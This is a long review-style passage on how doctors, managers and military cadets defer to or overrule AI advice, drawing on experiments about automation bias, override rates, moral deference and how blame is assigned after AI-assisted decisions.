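The rule works well when the doctor's and the system's mistakes are unrelated, sending 24 of the doctor's 30 mistakes to a colleague and requiring a second opinion in only 38 cases. When the mistakes are fully shared, 20 of the 30 get no second opinion, and the doctor becomes more confident about each. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) found that clinicians often became more confident when AI information matched their plan. A hospital that adopts the rule should therefore have a second doctor check a sample of the cases in which the first doctor and the system agree.

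Agreement also doesn't work as a check if the doctor looks at the machine's answer first. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel recognise that a doctor could work backwards from the machine's diagnosis to make her own fit. They suggest a system that responds only to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

Kempt and Nagel's rule does not strictly apply to Dr Parker, because she and PE-TER agree about the diagnosis and differ only about treatment. Pozzi and colleagues extend it to her case and find two problems. Treatment for a lung clot works only if it is prompt, so waiting for a colleague could harm the patient. The colleague might also recommend a third option. The delay would rule out asking a colleague if the patient were getting worse, but this patient is stable, and Dr Parker already plans to wait and watch. Any consultation might produce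 a third opinion, and even if the colleague disagrees with both recommendations, Dr Parker can find out why.

A second AI system would be faster. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, argue that patients should have a right to a second opinion, which another independent AI system might satisfy. They want this right to cover some urgent cases, where time pressure makes doctors more likely to rely too heavily on the first system. A second system could reveal errors if the two were independent. It would do less to help Dr Parker answer to the patient, since she might learn only that two machines recommend the full dose.

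### Finding out what the disagreement is about

Pozzi and colleagues think all three policies skip a step, because a doctor should work out what kind of disagreement she has with the AI before deciding whose view should prevail.

She and PE-TER may have different evidence. PE-TER may have relied mainly on the scan, while she has seen the patient and heard about the earlier treatment. They may instead have the same evidence and weigh it differently, for example if both consider the old bleeding but she thinks it is more serious. Or they may disagree about what matters. PE-TER's plan aims to prevent harm from the clot and hers aims to prevent bleeding, so "play it safe" supports both.

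Pozzi and colleagues argue that doctors and AI systems pick up different things, so both may be partly right when they disagree, and neither need have made a mistake. They list many responses besides deferring to the AI or overruling it, including suspending judgement, repeating a test, looking for more evidence, changing the dose or referring the patient to another specialist. Dr Parker might settle on the short course of anticoagulants, which would take PE-TER's advice into account without following it.

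The explanation of the disagreement is more convincing than this compromise. If PE-TER recommends the full dose only because it lacks information that Dr Parker has, she has no reason to meet it halfway and should instead ask what it would recommend with that information. A short course would also still expose the patient to a drug they fear. Splitting the difference makes more sense when two sources independently estimate the same quantity. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (2022) describes a "peer model" in which a hospital combines the probabilities that a doctor and an algorithm assign to each diagnosis. If one assigns 20 per cent and the other 40, the combined figure is 30. Two views about how much a patient should be willing to risk have no such midpoint.

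Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol could handle every disagreement. Hospitals might reasonably reply that they need some procedure. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues for a structured way of resolving such conflicts, although it accepts that the right one depends on the clinical context. If Dr Parker alone chooses how to respond, she can call any disagreement a difference in values and do what she already intended, and it would be hard to show that she had misused her discretion.

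The two positions are closer than they seem, because a procedure can include sorting disagreements by their cause. It could require Dr Parker to record whether PE-TER had the facts that influenced her, and whether she disputes its estimates or only the recommendation based on them. If PE-TER lacked some of those facts, she would get a new recommendation. If she disputed an estimate, she would ask a colleague or order another test. If the disagreement was about values, she would talk to the patient.

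The harder problem is that Dr Parker may be unable to tell which kind of disagreement she has. Pozzi and colleagues admit that the more kinds of evidence PE-TER can process, the harder it is for her to see how much weight it gave to each. As a partial remedy, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest in their editorial *Computer Says* that a system could display a "scope boundary" when a recommendation also depends on something only the patient can supply. That would have told Dr Parker that PE-TER's advice did not account for the patient's fears.

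Pozzi and Jongsma's *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine* leaves open whether doctors should tell patients about such disagreements. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* warns that patients cannot reasonably arbitrate between rival experts they are not equipped to assess. But Dr Parker can still ask how her patient would feel about another bleed. The patient knows this better than anyone and can answer without judging PE-TER's accuracy.

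### Deferring on facts and deferring on what to do

As in the infection example, agreeing on the facts may not settle what to do. Suppose PE-TER estimates that, among 100 patients like this one, the full dose would prevent two dangerous clots and cause three major bleeds. Treatment is then better only if a dangerous clot is more than one and a half times as bad as a major bleed. Dr Parker could accept both figures, doubt that a clot is that much worse, and so prefer monitoring.

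If she defers only on the estimates, she can still answer to the patient. She can describe the risks, say how she weighed them and explain why the patient's history made a difference. She may not know how PE-TER arrived at its figures, but doctors also rely on blood tests whose chemistry they could not explain. She still needs good grounds for trusting the figures, and she should know when they would not apply and which bleeds count as "major".

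Deferring on the recommendation itself means letting the system decide whether the risk of a bleed is worth taking. Philosophers disagree about whether people should ever defer on moral questions like this. Alison Hills argues against it in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In her example, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but begins to wonder whether it is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend and believes him when he says it is. Hills allows that Eleanor might then know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she would still lack moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out the answer in similar cases. Without that understanding, she could not give up meat for the reasons that make doing so right.

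Hills thinks people can take what others say about morality as advice to guide their own thinking. Dr Parker would do this if PE-TER's recommendation led her to ask whether she was too worried about bleeding, and she then answered the question herself.

David Enoch defends deference in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) by appealing to risk. Suppose you have repeatedly supported your country's wars and later concluded that you were wrong, while a friend judged them correctly from the start. When the next war approaches, you are less likely to support an unjust war if you defer to your friend. Enoch agrees that you lose something valuable if you don't understand the matter yourself, but he argues that it would be self-indulgent to put other people at greater risk for the sake of your own moral achievement.

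Enoch's argument is hard to resist when one adviser is more reliable about what is right. With AI advice, this is hard to establish. No test shows whether it was right to risk a bleed, though a later scan can show whether the clot grew. Dr Parker could review past disagreements and ask which decisions now seem better, as Enoch's example requires, but she would be using her own values to judge the system's. And if the reasons don't settle the choice, there is no right answer for the system to be more reliable about.

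The patient also has a claim to decide that does not depend on being a better judge. Raz himself thought that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and what happens to one's own body is plausibly one of them. Dr Parker should therefore give great weight to the patient's wishes even if PE-TER better predicts which treatment the patient will be glad of afterwards. Hiring is different because April has no comparable right to decide whether she gets the job. Herbert may defer to a reliable estimate of how long people with her background stay, but someone at the company still has to judge whether the risk that she leaves early justifies rejecting her.

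Suppose Dr Parker defers to PE-TER on what to do, gives the full dose, and the patient bleeds. Enoch's argument suggests that she may not deserve blame if she had strong evidence that PE-TER makes better treatment decisions than she does. She can also explain why she trusted it. But if the patient asks why avoiding a clot was worth the risk of another bleed, she cannot answer, because she never made that judgement.

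## How far advice moves people's decisions

Experiments can show how often real people defer to advice, as Dr Parker might have deferred to PE-TER. Most of these experiments concern *automation bias*, the tendency to follow automated advice without adequate checking, or to miss what an automated system does not flag. This bias produces two kinds of mistake, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. A doctor makes an *error of commission* by prescribing a drug because a system wrongly recommends it, and an *error of omission* by overlooking a tumour because the system did not mark it.

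Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed the bias to how people allocate their attention.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 46 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. The ten correct suggestions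 at the start had given the radiologists some reason to trust the system.

### Doctors given wrong advice

Newer trials use advice from real language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were given the original recommendations, while the other half were given a version in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70 per cent of the doctors chose to look at the advice.

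Doctors given error-free advice scored 85 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only three of the six cases had errors in the advice, so if the two groups scored the same on the other three, the gap in the cases with errors would be about 28 points.

That figure does not measure how far the errors misled doctors, because the trial had no group without advice. The comparison group received correct advice, so a doctor who completely ignored a planted error would probably still have scored lower for lack of that help. But wrong advice can make decisions worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below baseline in a simulated study of 223 health professionals.

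A Spanish experiment shows how much an unadvised comparison group can change estimates of the effect of advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every conversation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only 140 of the consultations, chosen at random. In the other 120, the researchers could check how often doctors agreed with suggestions they had not seen.

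| The assistant's main suggestion | Agreement when doctors saw it | Agreement when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| Right | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |

The first column shows that doctors' answers matched 57 per cent of the wrong suggestions. But 40 per cent of the doctors who saw no suggestion made the same mistake, presumably because the cases were misleading. The difference of roughly 17 percentage points is a better estimate of the advice's effect, though with so few cases it could be chance.

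The bottom row is calculated from the published totals, assuming that every suggestion that was not wrong was right. Seeing a right suggestion also raised agreement by roughly 17 points. More worryingly, on these figures the advice influenced the doctors about as much when it was wrong as when it was right. They still did better with the assistant overall, because it was right more often than not. The experiment was small, the cases were deliberately difficult, and one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

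Another way to establish a baseline is to record what the same person thinks without the advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI system displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120. This overstates how far the pathologists deferred to the system, because in 81 of the 93 they had already been wrong without it. In the other 12, they switched from a right answer. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses can have been right without the system, so wrong advice overturned at least three in ten of those.

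In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors working in dermatology to answer 16 examination-style questions each. After each answer, the doctors saw the response of a language model that looks up and cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they switched to its answer 64 per cent of the time. When they had been right and the model was wrong, they gave up their correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35 per cent).

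Much depended on whether the doctors thought the cited sources supported the model's answer:

| | Doctor saw support | Doctor saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the model's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 77% | 34% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the model was wrong | 35% | 92% |

The doctors' decisions depended on what the sources said, so they were not following the model blindly. The model was also right on 93 per cent of questions when most of the doctors rating it saw support in a source, and on 66 per cent when they did not. So some of the doctors who abandoned a correct answer may have been responding to real evidence that misled them. But the doctors rated the sources themselves, and those the model had already persuaded may have rated them generously. The lower row also covers only 48 decisions.

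There is less evidence on hiring. *BiasLab* (2026) describes a study in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI system chose the candidates it favoured up to 90 per cent of the time. People without AI assistance chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates, so the preference seems to have come from the advice.

### Advice that people ignore

People also reject advice that would have helped them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without access to a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

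*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* found the same problem in doctors examining the gullet for signs of disease. The doctors disregarded a correct suggestion and made the wrong decision in 16 per cent of cases. A correct suggestion led them to change a wrong decision to a right one in only 8 per cent.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 patient records from 16 Kenyan clinics that used a language model in 2024. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62 per cent of cases, which suggests that they often ignored the model. Yet in 67 of the 115 cases where the model recommended something harmful, that recommendation appeared in the final record. The review had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of those clinicians would have made the same mistake without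 the model.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, is more reassuring. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes which doctors had received a chatbot's assessment, and did hardly better than chance. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but doctors could still have copied a few errors. Such errors would barely change the notes as a whole, but might matter a great deal to the patients concerned.

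### Why an override rate does not measure control

An employer that wants to show its staff are in control might publish how often they overrule the AI adviser. Suppose three doctors answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an adviser that gets ten wrong. The first doctor overrules six of the ten errors and five of the 90 correct answers, 11 in all. The second also overrules 11 answers, but at random. The third always follows the adviser.

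| | Errors overruled, of 10 | Correct answers overruled, of 90 | Right decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective doctor | 6 | 5 | 91 |
| Random doctor | about 1 | about 10 | about 81 |
| Doctor who always follows | 0 | 0 | 90 |

The selective doctor keeps 85 of the adviser's 90 correct answers and corrects six of its ten errors, ending with 91 correct answers. The random doctor will on average correct 1.1 errors and spoil 9.9 correct answers, ending with about 81. Both have an override rate of 11 per cent, but control depends on whether they override the advice when it is wrong. Separate override rates for wrong and right advice are therefore more informative. These are 60 and 6 per cent for the selective doctor, and both are 11 per cent for the random doctor.

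In the ear study from the previous section, *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors rejected 34 per cent of the recommendations that contradicted them, and senior trainees rejected 16 per cent. The professors were right in 42 per cent of their 26 rejections, and the trainees in 47 per cent of their 30. With so few rejections, that difference means little, but there is no sign that the professors' extra rejections were well chosen. An employer who treated the rejection rate as a measure of independent judgement could therefore be misled.

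Accuracy doesn't measure control either, because a person can get good results without exercising any. The doctor who always follows the advice gets 90 of the 100 cases right without looking at any of them, just one fewer than the selective doctor. If the adviser improved until it erred in two cases in 100, and the selective doctor still overruled errors and correct answers at the same rates, she would get about 94 right and the doctor who always follows would get 98. Only the selective doctor would be responding to individual patients, and her patients would be worse off as a result.

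All these calculations require knowing which decisions were right. Companies seldom know this for hiring, and many moral choices have no agreed right answer.

### Advice on moral questions

Experiments on moral advice measure whether people change their minds, rather than whether they end up right. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) took this approach with 62 American military cadets, who had worked for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

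The cadets then read about a war in which they had to decide how many soldiers and civilians would die, choosing among five options that ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Next, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, which meant accepting more civilian deaths, and they chose again. Finally, the assistant advised them to minimise civilian deaths even if more soldiers died, and they chose a third time.

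After the first piece of advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, at 49 and 48 per cent. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed again after the opposite advice. About two thirds of the cadets ended with their original answer, and nearly all the others became more protective of civilians.

The cadets already knew roughly how many people would die under each option, so the advice gave them no new facts, but it may have drawn their attention to a consideration they had neglected. Their written explanations fit that reading. The share who mentioned reducing total deaths fell from 49 per cent after the first advice to 22 per cent after the second, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 33 to 57 per cent. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and hardly any said they were just following the assistant.

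However, people can make up reasons after choosing, and reasons that change as soon as the adviser does are weak evidence of deliberation. The study's design cannot show whether the cadets deliberated. Every cadet received the two pieces of advice in the same order, and the second pointed towards the answers most of them had first given. Nobody answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again.

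In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), researchers at the Belgian Royal Military Academy instead varied how aggressive the AI adviser was. Cadets played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack when enemies were present and there was a risk of collateral damage. They decided without AI, with an aggressive AI system and with a cautious one. The systems' input influenced their decisions in the morally difficult situations. This matters for procurement because whoever sets an adviser's level of aggression may affect how often officers attack, even though an officer makes every decision. In the Australian experiment described earlier, by contrast, AI labels made no detectable difference to cadets' decisions to shoot.

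People seem harder to sway once they have committed to an answer. For the fourth study in his University of Regensburg dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, Wolff (2026) asked 356 people to choose what to do in four dilemmas. Two were everyday conflicts between helping someone and suiting oneself, and two were about sacrificing one person to save several. After each choice, participants read two sentences of advice, supposedly from ChatGPT or from an earlier participant whose portrait appeared beside it, and chose again. The wording was the same for both advisers.

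When the advice opposed their choice, people switched to it 13 per cent of the time if it came from ChatGPT and 17 per cent if it came from a person, a difference that may be chance. The content mattered more:

| Opposing advice | Switched to it |
|---|---|
| Help the other person | 31 of 105 (30%) |
| Suit yourself | 20 of 187 (11%) |
| Refuse to sacrifice anyone | 17 of 83 (20%) |
| Sacrifice one to save several | 17 of 194 (9%) |

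People did not simply defer to whatever they read. Wolff suggests that advice works best when it agrees with accepted moral norms. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because only people who had chosen selfishly could receive opposing advice to be generous. They may have been less sure of their choice, or more embarrassed by it, than the people who had chosen generously. The dilemmas were also imaginary, and changing an answer had no consequences.

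Human and AI advice have similar effects, which suggests that "automation bias" is partly a misnomer. People may be generally inclined to take advice. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that Gaube and colleagues found the same in medicine, where wrong advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from an AI system or a radiologist.

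### What a change of mind shows

Suppose Dr Parker reads PE-TER's recommendation and switches to the full dose. She may have deferred to it. Or it may have prompted her to look at the scan again and notice that the clot was larger than she had thought, which is a good reason to switch. Or she might have changed her mind on a second look without any advice. Her decision is the same in all three cases, but only in the first has she stopped responding to the patient's condition.

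An experiment can separate these possibilities by giving advice with and without reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports such an experiment with 1,269 people. They were asked whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, they read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument, attributed either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor".

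| Share who thought pushing him was right | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a very large effect on participants' decisions, and adding arguments did not increase it. Krügel and colleagues conclude that advice offers people an easy way out of a painful dilemma. The participants who followed ChatGPT rated its moral authority at only 2.3 to 2.8 on a scale from 0 to 6, so they are very unlikely to have treated its opinion as expert evidence. Deference is the more natural explanation, at least for a dilemma that most people have no settled view about. But a bare recommendation might also have been enough to make participants dwell on the fact that five deaths are worse than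 one, which anyone can see without an argument.

The effect here was far larger than in Wolff's study, perhaps because the participants read the advice before they had answered, but the two experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure. Researchers can test this by varying the order alone. The timing of a recommendation has no bearing on what is wrong with the patient, so the facts of the case can't explain any difference the order makes. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that people who saw an AI recommendation first deferred to it more, and that the effect was particularly strong among doctors who saw a language model's explanation first.

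Most of these experiments keep the case the same and change the advice. To test responsiveness to reasons, an experiment has to change the case while the advice stays the same. In the trial with invented applications suggested earlier, an employer could give managers two versions of April's application, one with her covering letter and one without, along with advice that ranks her fourth both times. The figures below are invented.

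| | Keep April, letter included | Keep April, no letter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who see no ranking | 80% | 10% | 70 points |
| Managers who see her ranked fourth | 35% | 5% | 30 points |

The last column shows how much the letter affects the decision. In this example, managers who see the ranking respond less than half as much to the letter, although they still read the applications and sometimes overrule the software. To use this test, the employer only has to be sure that the letter should affect the decision. Nobody has to know who the best applicant is, so the same method would work for moral choices.

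In another Belgian experiment, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers simulated drone missions, with and without AI recommendations, and either 15 seconds or 4 seconds to decide. The participants attacked in 96 per cent of the situations that clearly justified it, 2 per cent of those that clearly did not, and 60 per cent of the morally difficult ones. The type of situation is the only factor the researchers report as having affected the attacks. The participants were plainly still responding to the facts, at least in the easy cases. In the difficult cases, they may still have often deferred to the AI, because advice to attack in some missions and hold back in others could change many decisions without changing the overall attack rate.

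Other research suggests that time does matter when the advice is wrong. Salatino and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with automated advice. Participants caught fewer of the system's mistakes with 12 seconds for each decision than with 25. Herbert also had 12 seconds for each application on his busiest mornings.

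## Who feels responsible and who is blamed

Suppose Herbert rejects April in his 12 seconds, and she later proves that the ranking was biased. Whether he *is* responsible depends on what he knew and controlled, while whether he *feels* responsible depends on what he thinks he knew and controlled. April, his employer and perhaps a jury decide whether to *hold* him responsible. The three answers can differ. A careful driver may feel guilty for years about an accident that nobody could have prevented, and the operators in Elish's moral crumple zones took more blame than their control over events warranted.

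Asking people whom they blame cannot settle who is responsible, but their answers are still useful. Someone who feels no responsibility for a decision has less motive to check the advice behind it. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, people also make a decision-making mechanism their own partly by seeing themselves as fair targets for blame. The blame that decision-makers expect from others may also affect whether they are willing to overrule an adviser.

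### When only one option is left

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten short flight videos. Each time the drone got into difficulty, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the first nine videos, the right action was always among those left. In the last, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how far they agreed that they were responsible for it.

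People with one action felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly. People with one action could still reject it, but that would not have saved the drone. Across all groups, participants rejected every action in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions.

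It is unclear whether these participants shifted the responsibility they no longer felt onto the AI, because the paper's abstract and results section disagree. According to the abstract, participants' judgements of the AI and its developer did not change between the groups. In the results section, Faas and colleagues report no change for the developer but a significant difference for the AI between the one-action and six-action groups.

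Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so the people with six actions had no more control over it than the people with one. Those with six felt more responsible because they thought they had a real choice. That was reasonable, but it means their sense of responsibility depended on how much control they seemed to have. An employer could exploit this by giving staff a second option that is plainly useless. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and think it would be unreasonable to hold someone responsible for choosing between one suitable action and one unsuitable one.

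The results also show why an employer might be tempted to remove the choice altogether. The group given only one action made better decisions than the others, but cutting the options from six to two brought no detectable improvement.

### Working with a machine or with a colleague

Other research seems to show that an AI partner makes people take on *more* responsibility. In the four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026), 1,801 people imagined a team of two that processed bank loans, made up of a human employee and either an AI system or a second employee. An internal audit found that the team had made a mistake, but nothing in the story indicated which member had made it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives the human's average share, or the first employee's if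 both were human.

| Study, person judged and mistake | With an AI | With a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Oneself, discrimination | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2. Someone else, falsified records | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2. Someone else, filing error | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3. Oneself, unaffordable loans | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
| 4. Someone else, discrimination | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4. Oneself, discrimination | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

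The human's share was 7 to 14 points higher when the other member was an AI. The top of that range is uncertain because Nyilasy and colleagues give the AI figure for falsified records as 64.59 in one place and 65.59 in another. In the first study, people with an AI partner gave themselves slightly less than half of the responsibility, but they assigned less of it to their partner than people with a human colleague did.

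Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see an AI as less free to act than a human colleague. In the second study, participants rated how much autonomy each team member had, and these ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 points of an average effect of 12.2. This evidence is only suggestive because the researchers measured the ratings but did not vary them. They did not preregister any of the studies.

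A bigger difficulty is that participants could not assign any responsibility to the bank or the software's developer. Someone who thinks software cannot be responsible for anything would have had to give the human all 100 points, even if the human had done nothing wrong. Nyilasy and colleagues consider an even split the correct answer, since participants had no evidence against either member. That assumes an AI can bear half the responsibility, which many philosophers would deny.

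An earlier result suggests the opposite. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system that was either on or off. On a 200-point scale, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash when the system was on, and 43 points less responsible for avoiding one. They gave the AI much more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one, although most described it as a tool.

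In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues described the same equipment without calling it AI, and concluded that the driver and the tool did not share responsibility. But the driver's average rating fell by 17 points when the tool was on, so the contrast between AI and ordinary equipment may be smaller than their conclusion suggests.

The findings about loan officers and drivers are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared having an AI's help with not having it, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner with a human one. Suppose a loan officer would bear 100 points of responsibility when working alone, 60 when working with an AI, and 50 when working with a colleague. The AI would then lower the officer's responsibility compared with working alone but raise it compared with working with a colleague.

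The tasks differed too. The drone supervisors made a choice and saw the drone crash, but the participants who imagined being loan officers learned only that their team had made some mistake. People who imagine a mistake may report what they think a good employee should feel. The loan team also shared its authority, so participants had to guess who had been in charge, and they could reasonably assume it was the human. The drone supervisors formally had the final say, but those with only one available action could see that it gave them little control.

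Researchers have not yet isolated the effect of authority on perceived responsibility. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* (2026) compared three ways of involving an AI in a fictional legal decision, but the AI's function, the person's authority and the opportunities to intervene changed together.

The way researchers ask about blame can also affect the answers. In *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues had people sort photographs of mushrooms into edible and poisonous with the help of an AI app. Participants then imagined that they had trusted a wrong recommendation and poisoned a friend. In the second of two experiments, 501 people rated their own blame and the AI's on separate scales. They blamed both about equally, and the two ratings were uncorrelated, so people who blamed the AI more did not blame themselves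 less. Asking people to divide a fixed amount of responsibility may therefore create a trade-off they would not otherwise make.

Participants blamed themselves more if they thought they could have spotted the app's mistake, which is roughly what the epistemic condition implies. Explanations had less consistent effects. In the first experiment, people who saw visual explanations of the app's answers blamed the AI slightly less, but Leichtmann and colleagues did not find this in the second experiment.

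### Punishment after following or defying advice

Rating someone's responsibility is free, but in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people had to pay to punish. Sixty deciders chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. The points were worth real money. Some deciders first read advice to be selfish or generous, written by either a person or the language model GPT-4. Then 633 evaluators, representative of the American public, judged every combination of advice and choice. For each one, they could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and the decider lost three points for each point spent.

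| Advice the decider received | Points spent on punishing a selfish choice | Points spent on punishing a generous choice |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| None | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Be generous | 6.1 | 1.7 |

Evaluators punished selfish choices less when the decider had followed selfish advice and more when the decider had defied generous advice. Both effects were small, and following selfish advice reduced the punishment by only about three of the decider's 100 points. Selfish advice explained about 2 per cent of the remaining variation in how much evaluators punished selfish choices, and generous advice about 1 per cent. Whether the decider had been selfish at all explained about 20 per cent.

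Evaluators punished generous people about a third of a point more for ignoring selfish advice. This small difference suggests that people may slightly dislike others ignoring advice, even when it leads to a better choice.

Whether a person or GPT-4 had written the advice made no detectable difference to the punishment. When evaluators divided responsibility for a selfish choice that followed advice, they gave a human adviser 38 points out of 100 and an AI adviser 36. Nyilasy and colleagues found a much larger gap in the same direction. The gap may be smaller here because the deciders had final authority, which left less doubt about who had made the choice. Leib and colleagues treat the responsibility ratings as exploratory.

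Evaluators knew which choice the advice favoured but did not read it, so the experiment did not test whether a persuasive argument would have been a better excuse. The advice also differed from a warning, such as the passenger's remark about a child behind the car, because the deciders already knew what the charity would lose.

### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

An AI system cannot pay damages, so a court has to assign the fault to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, such as a voice-cloning scam or the loss of a company's data. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI is not a legal person and divided the fault again among the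 other three.

About 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. One of them first assigned 10 per cent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. When blaming the AI was no longer an option, this participant assigned 25 per cent to the victim, 30 to the company and 45 to the user, so the company's share fell even though it had supplied the AI.

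Of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, 71 ended up giving a noticeably larger share to the user, the victim or both. That figure exaggerates the shift, because when one share disappears, all the others tend to grow. In 26 of 95 judgements, the user or victim gained more than a proportional increase would explain. Not all the users in these cases were taking advice, but the result suggests how an advised person could become a liability sink without any juror intending it.

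Legislators can decide in advance who is liable. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 2026 Colorado law that covers discrimination claims over important decisions that software has materially influenced. It divides liability between the software's developer and the organisation that deployed it, according to how much each was at fault. In a case like April's, that would direct attention to the supplier and the employer. American law also generally makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, so Herbert might bear the blame within the company while the company pays the damages.

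### Doctors who followed or overruled the system

Most of the evidence on legal blame for decisions made with AI advice concerns medicine. *Fault Lines* (Garris, 2025) describes a Brown University experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The experimenters varied whether an AI system had also examined the scan, what it had found, and whether jurors learned how often it made mistakes. AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives some of the exact figures.

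| What the jurors learned | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and they learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alarms are false | 49% |

Agreeing with the AI helped the radiologist's defense only slightly, whereas overruling a correct alarm hurt it considerably. The jurors had some justification, since an alarm is evidence and someone who has been warned should take more care. How much more depends on how reliable the alarm is, so it makes sense that error rates affected the verdicts. But the jurors who heard that half of the AI's alarms were false may have been too forgiving, because an even chance of a brain bleed is an excellent reason to examine a scan again.

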